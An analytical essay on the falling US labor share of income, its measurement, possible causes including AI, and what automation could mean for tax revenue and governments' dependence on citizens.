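The labor share is the part of national income that people receive for working. It comes closer than tax records to showing whose work produced the income, because tax records show only who pays the government. If machines took over most work, the labor share would eventually fall toward zero. In the United States, it is now at or near its lowest level on record. Economists disagree about why, and a low share does not always mean that a country can do without its workers.

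### How statisticians calculate it

Labor share = 100 × (pay for work ÷ total income)

Pay includes wages, bonuses and employers' contributions to pensions and health insurance. Total income may mean GDP, gross domestic income (GDP counted from the income side) or the output of businesses alone.

Self-employed people are hard to fit into this formula. A plumber who makes $70,000 from his own business earns part of it by working and part of it as a return on his van and tools, and his accounts do not separate the two. Suppose a country has a GDP of 100. Its 80 employees earn 50 between them, its 20 self-employed people earn 10, and the other 40 goes to profits, rent, interest and taxes on products. The main statistical bodies would calculate three different labor shares:

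| Treatment of the self-employed | Used by | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | US national accounts | 50% |
| Assume they earn as much as the average employee | European Commission (per person), US Bureau of Labor Statistics (per hour) | 62.5% |
| Assume they earn as much as employees with similar jobs and education, here 0.4 each | International Labour Organization (ILO) | 58% |

The second method assigns the self-employed 12.5 when they made only 10, so it can overstate labor's share. The choice of method matters most in poor countries, where a large part of the workforce is self-employed.

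Depreciation also affects the result. If firms spend 15 of the 100 on replacing worn-out equipment, employees receive 50 percent of gross income but 59 percent of income after depreciation. AI could widen this gap, because chips become obsolete within a few years while factory buildings last for decades. Part of a fall in labor's gross share might then reflect spending on replacement chips rather than a gain for owners.

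Stock-based pay makes it harder to separate labor income from capital income. The US accounts generally count stock options as pay when employees exercise them, which may be years after they did the work, so a stock market boom can raise the labor share. The share could also hold steady while the income behind it went to far fewer people, because an AI researcher who earns $10 million a year adds as much to labor income as 200 nurses who earn $50,000 each.

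Multinational companies can distort labor's share of income by distorting GDP, the total that pay is divided by. Ireland's GDP grew by about a quarter in 2015, largely because foreign companies moved patents and other assets there. If total pay had started at 45 percent of GDP and stayed constant, that growth alone would have cut labor's share to 36 percent. Ireland's statistical office now publishes a modified measure of national income that removes much of this distortion.

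### The newest figures

The United States has two main data series on labor's share of income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* series divides pay by the output of businesses other than farms. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Shares of gross domestic income* covers the whole economy but counts only employees' pay.

| | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Bureau of Economic Analysis |
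|---|---|---|
| First year | 1947 | 1929 |
| Highest | 66.2% (late 1960) | 58.4% (1970) |
| 2025 | – | 50.9% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% | 49.6% |
| Earlier low | None lower | 49.5% (1929) |

The 52.7 percent figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and the 49.6 percent figure from International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The latter predicts that 2026 will be the first year since records began in which workers receive less than half of national income, but it would actually be the first since 1929, when the series starts.

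Employees received 53 percent of national income in 1950 and almost exactly the same share in 2019. The business series, by contrast, held roughly steady, mostly between 60 and 65 percent, from the Second World War until the early 2000s, as Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) notes, and then dropped. One likely reason for the difference is that many Americans in 1950 ran their own farms and shops. As people left such work for paid jobs, their earnings began to count as employee compensation, which hid a decline elsewhere. In both series, the share has fallen quickly since 2020.

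A record low in a single quarter is weak evidence because statisticians often revise the figures. They first put the share for early 2026 at 54.1 percent and then cut it to 53.7, according to Quartz (2026). That revision of 0.4 percentage points is large compared with the fall in the business share, which was about 0.9 points in the year to the third quarter. Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* reports that statisticians also announced a record low in January 2026 and later revised it upwards.

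The decline is less clear outside the United States. The ILO estimates that labor's share of income worldwide fell by 0.6 percentage points between 2019 and 2022. But *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) finds that the average share in eleven other rich countries, including Japan, Germany and Britain, rose slightly between 1995 and 2021.

### Cheaper machines and automated tasks

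One explanation for the American decline is that computers and other equipment became cheaper, so firms bought more of them. Whether this lowers labor's share depends on how easily firms can substitute machines for people, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If machines become 10 percent cheaper relative to labor and the elasticity is 1.5, firms use about 15 percent more machinery per worker, so they spend a larger share on machines and a smaller share on labor. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use only about 5 percent more, and labor's share rises.

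Autor and Kausik estimate an elasticity of 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other eleven countries together, though the second figure is imprecise. If these estimates are right, cheaper machines alone should have raised labor's share a little.

Automation can still lower labor's share by changing which tasks machines can do. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarizes a framework from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which production consists of many tasks. Suppose there are 100 tasks, each accounting for 1 percent of spending, and people do 60 of them. If machines take over ten of those, labor's share falls from 60 to 50 percent. But production also becomes cheaper, which raises demand for the work people still do, and new tasks may appear. If ten new tasks for people were added to the original 100, labor's share would rise back to about 55 percent.

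Wages can rise while the share falls, because:

Average wage = labor share × output per worker

In the example, the average wage rises if output per worker grows by more than 20 percent. Autor and Kausik calculate that the falling share contributed about 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Their result assumes competitive markets, and they would expect wages to fall if the share had dropped because firms gained market power. Acemoglu and Restrepo, however, found that one more industrial robot per thousand workers in local US labor markets reduced wages by 0.42 percent and the employment-to-population ratio by 0.2 percentage points. Comparisons between places can miss benefits that spread nationwide, such as lower prices, so both findings may be right.

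### Dominant firms, trade, bargaining and measurement

The labor share can also fall without any change in how companies use workers. Suppose ordinary firms pay 70 percent of their income to labor and a few very profitable ones pay 30 percent. If the profitable firms grow from 20 to 40 percent of the economy, the national share falls from 62 to 54 percent. Recent profits are consistent with this "superstar firm" explanation. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* that US profit margins reached a record 14.9 percent of GDP in the second quarter of 2026.

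Trade lowers labor's share when companies move factory work abroad but keep the profits from design and branding at home. The share also falls when workers lose bargaining power and accept lower pay for the same work, as can happen when unions shrink or a town has only one large employer. The eleven countries in Autor and Kausik's comparison could buy the same computers and import the same goods as the United States, yet their average share did not fall. This points to causes that were stronger in America, such as dominant firms and weak unions, although the data for the other countries cover only about 26 years.

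*The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that much of the concern comes from misreading the accounts. National income includes the rent that homeowners would receive if they let their homes. Rental income rose by 92 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries rose by 68 percent. Expensive housing therefore lowers the labor share even if employers treat their staff no differently. This is a fair criticism of the whole-economy series, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves owner-occupied housing out of business output, and its series has also fallen to a record low.

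These explanations imply different things about how much a state depends on its citizens. With automation, employers need fewer people for a given job, and with offshoring, they need foreigners instead. A company that breaks a union still needs its workers but pays them less. If house prices caused the fall in labor's share, the country depends on its workers as much as before.

### What has AI contributed so far?

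No study from 2025 or 2026 has isolated AI's effect on the national labor share, and the timing suggests AI cannot explain most of the decline. Employee compensation fell from 56.6 percent of national income in 2000 to 52.2 percent in 2014, long before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The share fell by another 2.1 percentage points between 2022 and the third quarter of 2026.

Observers disagree about how much AI has contributed to labor's record-low share of income. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the record low largely predate AI. He credits older kinds of automation, cost-cutting and slower hiring after the pandemic. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, attributes the low share at least partly to AI adoption. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that AI had displaced relatively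 few workers, although Reuters also quotes him on signs that it is replacing younger and less experienced ones.

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) finds that AI has so far mostly helped people with their tasks, while the gains to owners remain concentrated and only partly reach workers' pay. The paper draws this conclusion with moderate confidence from figures on productivity, pay and profits, which do not separate AI's effects from those of other causes.

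AI may also lower labor's share of income without replacing any workers. If a chipmaker's profits rise sharply because other companies are building data centers, capital's share of national income grows immediately. In the third quarter of 2026, hours worked in US businesses were 0.2 percent higher than a year earlier, while output was 2.6 percent higher. Employers were using about as much labor as before and keeping more of what it produced.

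### Could a stable share be misleading?

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what might happen as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the ability to perform every task that people can. In their model, machines learn tasks in order of complexity, starting with the simplest. Investment in machines raises wages by making people more productive at the remaining tasks, but automation also lowers wages by pushing more people into fewer tasks.

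The outcome depends on whether human work has a limit of complexity that machines can reach. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), in which Korinek summarizes the model, describes four scenarios:

| Scenario | Assumption | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Some tasks are always too complex for machines | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise for a time, then collapse |
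| Aggressive AGI | Machines reach that point sooner | Collapse sooner |
| Temporary collapse | Automation outpaces investment for a while | Fall, then recover |

In the early years, wages rise in both the baseline AGI scenario and business as usual. Wages later collapse in the AGI scenario, after which a person earns no more than a computer would for the same work. The economy then grows by 18 percent a year, but labor's share of it shrinks dramatically. An observer cannot tell from past wages and labor shares which scenario is under way, because the two differ in tasks that machines have not yet attempted.

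The labor share could even rise shortly before it collapsed. For example, a product might sell for $100 and require $40 of routine work by machines and $60 of planning by people, with neither able to do the other's part. If the cost of the machines' work falls to $10, and good planners are scarce enough to demand the $30 saved, labor's share rises from 60 to 90 percent. If a company then releases software that can do the planning for $5, no employer has to pay a person more than that, even though the latest published labor share is the highest ever.

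*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar danger on a larger scale, arguing that AI could push labor's share towards zero while GDP grows quickly, so the economy would look healthy as people lost influence over it. The paper also says that the US share has stayed around 60 percent for over a century. This overstates its stability, since employees' share rose by nine points between 1929 and 1970, but the paper's warning does not depend on that claim.

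### The case that labor's share will hold

ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*, published in May 2026, argues that a collapse in labor's share is highly unlikely. Industrial machinery, computers and the internet all displaced workers, who moved into other jobs, including ones the new technology created. By ITIF's figures, the US labor share stayed mostly between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023 and fell by an average of only 0.1 percent a year. ITIF also models how far the share would have to drop before tax revenue fell, but does not estimate how likely such a drop is.

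The job market supports ITIF's view so far. Businesses have not cut total hours, and International Business Times reports that weekly claims for unemployment benefits have dropped to their lowest level in decades. But the labor share can fall even if displaced workers find new jobs. If an accountant on $90,000 becomes a care worker on $45,000, she is still employed, but her labor income has halved. Labor's share of income in the business sector fell by 1.6 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, when few people were losing their jobs. Single years often deviate from the long-run average, but employees' share of national income has also fallen by more than 1 percent a year since 2023.

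ITIF's argument also holds only if the economy keeps creating new work that people do better than machines. In the simulation in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labor share eventually settles at about 60 percent if new tasks fully offset automation, and at about 40 percent if none appear. The number of new tasks is an assumption of the simulation, so it doesn't show which result is more likely.

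History is a reasonable guide as long as machines can do only some kinds of work. Calculators could do arithmetic but not bookkeeping, so people who lost arithmetic jobs could find other work. If an AI system could learn new jobs as quickly and cheaply as people can, it would compete for those jobs too. ITIF says there is little reason to believe AI will be fundamentally different, but it gives no evidence about the limits of what AI can learn. Its case is therefore stronger for the next few years than for a future in which Korinek and Suh's baseline assumption comes true.

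### Do low labor shares go with weak accountability?

Autor and Kausik write that mineral-rich economies typically have low labor shares and poor records of democratic freedom. The labor shares are low in large part because oil can dominate an economy while employing very few people. Suppose the oil sector generates 70 percent of a country's income and pays 3 percent of what it generates to workers, while the rest of the economy pays 60 percent. The national labor share is then about 20 percent.

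That figure would still overstate how much the state needs its citizens' work. In the Gulf, much of the pay in private business goes to foreigners. Many citizens work for the government, which can pay them out of oil revenue, and the accounts count their salaries as labor income even if the jobs exist mainly to distribute that money. A fair comparison with a democracy must separate citizens from foreigners and taxpayer-funded salaries from oil-funded ones, and the standard series do neither.

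Norway is an exception to this pattern, as Autor and Kausik note. Ireland's GDP figures give it a low labor share, but its voters can still remove the government. A low labor share would also have hidden how badly Spain needed its drafted miners in Peru, because it paid them little.

Politics may also affect pay. The economist Dani Rodrik found in 1999 that manufacturing wages are higher in democracies than in autocracies with similar productivity. If voters and free unions win workers a larger share of income, a low share may result from weak accountability rather than cause it. The link between the two is real, but it is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if AI reduced labor's share in an established democracy. Such a fall would deserve the most attention if employers also needed fewer people to produce the same output.

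### Measuring AI's share of GDP

Labor's share of income can fall because AI, landlords or dominant firms have gained the income, and the share alone doesn't show which. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately, which would help distinguish these explanations. If labor's share fell from 55 to 47 percent while AI's rose from 2 to 10 percent, the replacement of workers by AI would be a plausible cause. If AI's share rose by the same amount but labor's stayed at 55 percent, AI would probably be displacing older machines and software.

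Statisticians would first have to define AI's share of income. Economic models can assume a number. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), for example, gives AI 20.6 percent of income and labor 53 percent in its baseline. A statistical office could add up the value that AI companies produce, but that total would include their employees' pay and miss AI that a bank or a factory runs for itself.

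Spending on AI is no substitute for labor's share as an indicator, partly because much of that spending goes abroad. US net imports of the large computers used in AI servers reached an annual rate of $450 billion in mid-2026, according to Roytburg. GDP statistics count an imported server as investment, then subtract the same amount as an import, so buying one adds nothing to GDP.

A greater difficulty is that cheap AI would have a small share of GDP even if it did a lot of work. Suppose an insurer pays its claims staff $5 million a year and replaces them with an AI service costing $500,000. If statisticians count what the insurer pays, AI's contribution is $500,000. The other $4.5 million goes to shareholders as profit or to customers through lower prices, with none of it counted as AI income. If competition then cuts the price of the service to $50,000, AI's measured contribution falls by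 90 percent, even though replacing the staff has become cheaper.

A second figure could value AI's work at the wages people would have charged to do it, which here would be $5 million. This would better measure how much human work AI had replaced, but it would require surveys of which tasks companies had automated and what they used to pay for them. It would also need to exclude work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as writing a million personalized advertisements.

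## How much tax revenue comes from wages, and how would AI change it?

When labor's share of income falls, a government collects less tax on pay. This matters more for governments that rely heavily on such taxes, and estimates of that reliance differ for the United States. In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study for the research institute RAND, Price and Suresh (2026) report that 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024 came from individual and payroll taxes, which they describe as taxes on labor income. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) estimate that labor supplies about three-quarters of federal revenue. The estimates differ mostly because people also pay personal income tax on investments and business profits.

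### Which part of income tax comes from work?

In 2023 payroll taxes made up about 36 percent of federal tax revenue and individual income tax about 49 percent. Korinek and Lockwood count payroll taxes in full, because they come out of earnings. About one-fifth of individual income tax falls on business and investment income, such as dividends, capital gains and the profits of family firms, so they count only the other four-fifths:

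Labor's share of federal taxes = 36 + (0.8 × 49) ≈ 75 percent

Counting all income tax would give 85 percent, almost the same as RAND's figure. Three-quarters is the better estimate, but still only a rough guide to how much the government needs people to work. It includes tax on retirement income, even though retired people have already stopped working. It also leaves out business income that is really pay for work, such as most of what a self-employed plumber earns.

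Both estimates cover only the federal government. States and cities rely much more on sales and property taxes, so wages matter less to American government as a whole. The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) gives the mix for all levels of government in 2023, the latest year with final data:

| Share of all tax revenue | OECD average | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 23.7% | 40.0% |
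| Social contributions, including US payroll taxes | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| Corporate income tax | 11.9% | 8.6% |
| Property taxes | 5.1% | 11.3% |
| Consumption taxes | 31.2% | 16.6% |
| Other taxes | 2.6% | 0.1% |

If four-fifths of American income tax comes from wages and pensions, about 56 percent of the country's tax revenue comes from labor (23.5 + 0.8 × 40).

For other countries, the OECD (2025) has published the first split of personal income tax by source of income, covering 29 members. Most EU countries take a sample of individual tax returns and simulate how much tax people owe on each kind of income. Others use totals for each tax bracket, or start from the tax that employers withhold from wages and adjust it for refunds and for tax on pensions. Personal income tax raised an average of 8.6 percent of GDP in the 29 countries, of which wages supplied 6.0 points, pensions and benefits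 1.2, self-employment 0.9 and capital 0.5.

Wages therefore supply about 70 percent of personal income tax. Applying that figure to the OECD average suggests that wages provide about 42 percent of all taxes, including social contributions. The split is less reliable for capital than for wages. In the Netherlands, capital's contribution is negative because the mortgage interest deduction counts against it.

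### Comparing taxes on labor and capital

People pay consumption taxes out of wages, dividends and pensions alike, so these are not clearly taxes on either labor or capital. One solution is to leave them out and compare only the taxes on labor income and capital income, known as factor taxes. Pierre Bachas, Matthew Fisher-Post, Anders Jensen and Gabriel Zucman have compiled figures on these taxes for more than 150 countries, starting in 1965. They assign social contributions to labor and corporate and property taxes to capital, and split personal income tax between the two. Dividing the taxes on each kind of income by the amount of that income gives its effective tax rate.

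They found that the average rate on labor had risen by about 10 percentage points since the 1960s, while the rate on capital had fallen by about 5, mainly because of cuts in rich countries. Governments could therefore come to rely more on taxing workers even as workers' share of income fell. The share of factor taxes that labor supplies depends on both:

Labor's share of factor taxes = 100 × (labor share × tax rate on labor) ÷ (labor share × tax rate on labor + capital share × tax rate on capital)

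Suppose labor receives 60 percent of income and pays 30 percent of it in tax, while capital pays 20 percent. AI then cuts labor's share of income to 40 percent:

| | Before AI | After AI | After AI, with a higher tax on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor's share of income | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Tax rate on capital | 20% | 20% | 23.3% |
| Taxes from labor, as % of income | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Taxes from capital, as % of income | 8 | 12 | 14 |
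| **Total revenue, as % of income** | 26 | 24 | 26 |
| **Labor's share of factor taxes** | 69% | 50% | 46% |

The government now relies less on workers' taxes, but it has lost 8 percent of its revenue. If it makes up the loss by taxing capital more, labor's share of factor taxes falls further. If it instead raises the tax rate on labor to 35 percent, labor's share recovers to 54 percent. The indicator therefore depends partly on how the government responds to the lost revenue.

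If the state ran short of money, taxpayers might also gain influence for a time, as Castile's cities did after the Armada. But owners of capital would be able to pay the most tax after AI, so most citizens might gain little from any new bargain.

### How much revenue would governments lose?

Price and Suresh simulate AI displacing 10 percent of the workforce and, as a hypothetical extreme, replacing all human labor. They also vary whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI's owners can charge monopoly prices or have to sell close to what the systems cost to run.

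With monopoly pricing, most of the wages that employers save become business profits. The government taxes these profits, but corporate tax rates are roughly half the rates on labor, so revenue still falls. With at-cost pricing, competition passes the savings on to customers, so the government loses the tax on wages and gains little from taxing profits. It also collects less tax from firms that cannot compete with cheap AI services.

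New jobs would limit the damage, but Price and Suresh expect a fiscal shock equivalent to a recession even if displaced workers found work at similar pay. Workers who didn't find such work would also spend less, which would reduce other companies' sales and taxes.

A rough calculation, much simpler than RAND's simulations, shows why the pricing of AI matters. It assumes that taxes on labor supply 75 percent of federal revenue, that the government taxes profits at half the rate it taxes wages, that displaced workers earned average pay and find no new jobs, and that nothing else changes.

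| Change in federal revenue | AI replaces 10% of workers | AI replaces all workers |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly pricing | −4% | −38% |
| At-cost pricing | −8% | −75% |

The losses would be larger if AI replaced highly paid office workers first, as Price and Suresh warn, because these workers pay a disproportionate share of federal taxes. If the displaced tenth had paid a quarter of all taxes on labor, revenue would fall by 9 percent with monopoly pricing and 19 percent with at-cost pricing. Falling prices would offset some of the loss, since the government could buy more with each dollar, but its existing debts would not shrink.

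Economic growth could more than make up for these losses. TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) summarizes a study by John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab. They project that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, by 2030. The gain would be about twice as large if labor kept its 2026 share of income.

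The United States taxes capital more lightly than labor in practice, even though the top rates on paper can add up to a similar amount. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) compares a top rate of 37 percent on labor income with 21 percent on corporate profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains. Both of the lower rates can apply to the same profit. If a company makes $100 and pays $21 in tax, an owner who later sells shares at a gain of the remaining $79 could owe about $19 more, for a total of about $40. Owners usually pay less than this because they can put off selling, and because retirement accounts and charitable endowments shelter much of the capital from tax.

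In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimate the tax rate the government would effectively collect on income from capital. They assume a rate of about 10 percent on new investments that earn a normal return, and 28 percent on existing assets and exceptional profits. Averaging the two and allowing for evasion gives 15 percent, compared with an average tax rate of 25.9 percent for the richest fifth of households.

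In the most extreme scenario, AI raises productivity growth by one percentage point a year and permanently displaces many workers, and all the extra income goes to rich owners of capital. After 30 years, GDP is 35 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and federal debt is lower by 49 percent of GDP. If the extra income were taxed at 25.9 percent, debt would be lower by 94 percent of GDP. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* concludes from this that how the country taxes capital matters more for its debt than whether it taxes AI.

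Dynan and colleagues find a revenue gain where RAND finds a loss, largely because they treat AI's profits as an addition to existing wages. They do not estimate the revenue lost when displaced workers' pay turns into profit, though they suggest the loss might be small if most of those workers were poorly paid. RAND assumes that AI takes over work that people now do, including well-paid work. Which result is closer to the truth depends on whose jobs AI takes and how fast the economy grows as it does.

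ITIF also argues that growth would protect revenue. In its model, labor's share of US income would have to fall from 57 to about 52 percent in one year to push tax revenue below its starting level, and growth would reverse the loss the following year. To keep revenue below that level for ten years, the share would have to fall to roughly 21 percent. Staying above the starting level is a weak test of whether a government can pay its bills, because the cost of pensions, health care and public salaries would also rise over ten years. It is an even weaker test of whether the government depends on its citizens, since a government could pass it with labor's share at 25 percent and no longer need most people's taxes.

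Countries without large AI companies would fare worse. If a German insurer replaced its staff with an American AI service, for example, Germany would lose the tax on their wages and could not tax the American company's profits. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, simulates six scenarios for an average OECD country. Over ten years, total tax revenue ranges from roughly flat to 15 percent lower, and the loss reaches 28 percent including the cost of supporting displaced workers.

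### Taxing what people spend

A government that can no longer raise enough from wages could tax spending instead. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, describe two possible stages after today's economy. In the first, machines do most of the work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems operate largely on their own and also use a growing share of resources, for example to build data centers and power plants for themselves. The main source of tax changes each time:

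| | Taxes on labor | Taxes on consumption | Taxes on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Main | Supporting | Supporting |
| First stage | Irrelevant | Main | Supporting |
| Second stage | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Main |

Consumption taxes work in the first stage because both owners and workers pay them. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. A consumption tax at rate c is equivalent to taxing both at c ÷ (1 + c), so a 25 percent tax on purchases equals a 20 percent tax on wages and existing wealth. A worker who earns $100 buys goods worth $80 and pays $20 in tax under either system. A shareholder who spends $100 of old savings also pays $20, but she would pay nothing on it under a tax on wages alone.

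As wages shrink, the part of the tax that falls on wealth remains. The tax also exempts the return on new investment, so it does not discourage companies from building more productive machines. But the government has to wait for revenue until the owners spend their money, and rich people save much of theirs.

Consumption taxes fail in the second stage because the AI systems reinvest most of what they earn, leaving little for people to buy. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the systems' capital directly. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4 percent. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys other possible taxes on AI.

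Consumption taxes are an ambiguous sign of dependence on citizens because the government may have supplied the money that people spend. Suppose households earn $60 billion in wages after income tax and spend it all, including $12 billion in consumption tax. AI then cuts their after-tax wages to $20 billion, and the government taxes AI profits to pay them $40 billion in benefits. They still spend $60 billion and pay $12 billion in consumption tax, but two-thirds of that tax, or $8 billion, now comes from government benefits.

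A better measure would count consumption tax only in proportion to the spending that people finance from wages. In this example, the measure would fall from $12 billion to $4 billion. Statisticians could estimate it from household surveys, but families with both a salary and a benefit do not record which one they use for each purchase. Statisticians would therefore have to assume that these families' spending is split in proportion to their income from each source.

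Governments also collect income tax on money they pay out themselves. A quarter of Denmark's personal income tax, or 6.3 percent of GDP, comes from pensions and social benefits. Some of this is tax on workplace pensions, which people built up while working. But taxing state pensions and unemployment benefits only lowers the net cost of providing them. Recipients could not bring down the government by refusing to pay this tax, because the government could deduct it before sending the money.

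People who pay tax out of benefits may still think of themselves as taxpayers and demand something in return. Tax collection had a similar effect in Kananga, but residents there paid with their own money. Even if benefit recipients became as politically active as Kananga's residents, they would have little revenue to withhold if officials ignored them.

### AI, tax law, stock booms and aging

There is no clear sign yet that AI has reduced the taxes governments collect on wages. In 2024, personal income tax rose as a share of GDP in 28 of the 36 OECD countries with preliminary data, and social contributions rose in 26. The OECD links this to recovering real wages and higher contributions. Average total tax revenue reached a record 34.1 percent of GDP. The detailed figures are too old to show whether AI has had an effect. The OECD's *Tax revenue context* still used 2023 data for the average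 OECD tax mix, and the split of income tax by source takes more than a year and a half to compile.

Even before generative AI came into wide use, wages were providing a smaller share of personal income tax in most of the countries the OECD studied. The share fell in 19 of 29 countries between 2011 and 2023, but income tax on wages rose as a share of GDP in 18 of the 29. Many governments were collecting more from workers while revenue from other sources grew even faster, so a falling share alone does not show that workers had become less important.

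Corporate tax's share of tax revenue also grew before AI could have had much effect. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026) reports that it rose from an average of 12.3 percent in 2000 to 17.3 percent in 2023 across 135 countries and territories. An average can also change because countries join the group. Personal income tax fell from around 30 percent of OECD tax revenue in the 1980s to 23.7 percent in 2023, and about two points of that decline came from adding members in eastern Europe and Latin America.

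Changes in tax law are the easiest to adjust for. Researchers can recalculate labor's share of taxes on labor and capital with both tax rates held at their earlier levels. For labor, they can use the OECD's effective tax rate, which is income tax on wages plus social contributions, divided by employees' total pay. Suppose labor's share of income falls from 60 to 55 percent while the government raises its tax on labor from 30 to 33 percent and keeps its tax on capital at 20 percent. Labor's share of these taxes falls from 69 to 67 percent, but at the old rates it would have fallen to 65 percent.

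Tax rates change enough to make this adjustment worthwhile. In Britain, the share of an average single worker's labor cost that went to the government rose by 2.45 percentage points in 2025, according to the OECD. Employers had to pay higher social contributions, and inflation pushed more of people's pay above tax thresholds that had not risen with prices.

A stock boom is harder to separate from a lasting change. Fortune (2026) notes that rising AI shares may produce capital gains tax only when investors sell them. Capital's share of taxes could therefore jump in a year when people work as much as before, then fall after a crash. Averaging over several years or looking at capital gains tax on its own would help, but 25 OECD countries do not report that tax separately. A boom can also raise the tax that statisticians attribute to labor, because the European Commission's method counts employees'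 stock options as pay.

Property taxes on data centers may be a more lasting source of revenue than taxes on capital gains. In 2025, Loudoun County, Virginia, reduced residents' tax burden partly because data centers were paying so much property tax. The county still depends on residents for other revenue, but this is an early case of taxes on AI-related property replacing some of what residents used to pay.

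AI could also make its effect on these figures harder to see by making tax easier to collect. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* suggests that it could help the US tax authority choose whom to audit and recover more unpaid tax. If better audits raised payments from workers, wages would seem a more important source of revenue. But the government would need less of the willing cooperation that Levi describes, because it could catch people who refused to pay without hiring many more inspectors.

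Population aging reduces taxes on wages because more people retire and fewer work. *The impact of population ageing on tax revenues in OECD countries*, a June 2026 working paper, estimates that aging could lower average tax revenue by one percent of GDP by 2060, and by more than two percent in over ten countries, according to RegFollower. The OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026) warns that aging and labor-replacing technology could both reduce labor income, which pays for most countries' pensions and benefits.

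Aging and AI could reduce the share of taxes that comes from wages by the same amount but have opposite effects on workers' bargaining power. In an aging country without much automation, employers compete for fewer workers, so each one becomes harder to replace. AI lets employers do without more of their workers. If the cause is aging, employment among people aged 25 to 54 should hold steady and their pay should keep pace with output per worker. If their employment falls and their pay lags behind output per worker while total output grows, automation is a more likely explanation.

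## Would AI income affect governments the way oil income does?

If automation reduces the taxes that workers pay, governments will turn to the profits of the companies that own the machines. Two works from 2025 argue that relying on this money would change governments much as oil has changed some of them. Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* compares states that live on AI income with rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues think governments serve their people partly because of elections, but perhaps more because the state needs workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If automation removes that need, a country could lose this safeguard without anyone voting for the change.

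### Five claims and their critics

Together the two works make five claims:

1. AI replaces human labor as the main source of economic value.
2. The state captures part of the gain.
3. Producing that gain takes few citizens.
4. Rulers who need less from people concede less to them.
5. Votes, courts and custom do not make up the difference.

The argument depends on all five claims. If each claim had an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 percent.

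ITIF and others doubt that AI will replace most labor, because earlier machines did not. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson wrote in 2023 that AI did not seem to be advancing far enough to cause mass joblessness. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, replies that the machines of the industrial revolution took over physical tasks, so people could move into work that needed more thought. Because AI competes with people at thinking, Carvalho argues, there may be no more advanced work for them to move into. AI has also advanced a great deal since 2023, which weakens the objection.

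Some jobs might survive because customers prefer human workers. Drago and Laine agree that most parents would want a human teacher, but argue that the state would have no financial reason to fund schools once educated workers stopped bringing in revenue. Their argument assumes that governments fund schools mainly for the financial return, so it depends on the fourth claim, that rulers give people less when those people are less needed.

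Governments may also fail to capture much of the gain from AI. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) notes that multinationals already avoid tax by moving ownership of software and other intangible assets to subsidiaries in low-tax countries. Governments can respond by taxing sales inside their borders, and they control permits and power supplies that data centers need. If these measures failed, governments would still need citizens' taxes, but citizens would hardly benefit because they would have little income left to tax.

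The AI industry needs people to build and wire data centers and to make chips. Drago and Laine accept that people may go on doing physical work until robots improve. A small group with scarce skills can also bargain hard, as Silicon Valley's engineers have done for high salaries and free meals. But there is no obvious reason why their leverage would protect people outside the industry, such as a retired bus driver.

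Evidence from oil states gives only mixed support to the idea that rulers concede less to citizens when they need them less. Drago and Laine themselves quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were autocracies that earned slightly more than $8,000 per person in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. Oman's ruler built up public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's entourage kept the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that credible threats of revolt lead rulers to build welfare states like Oman's.

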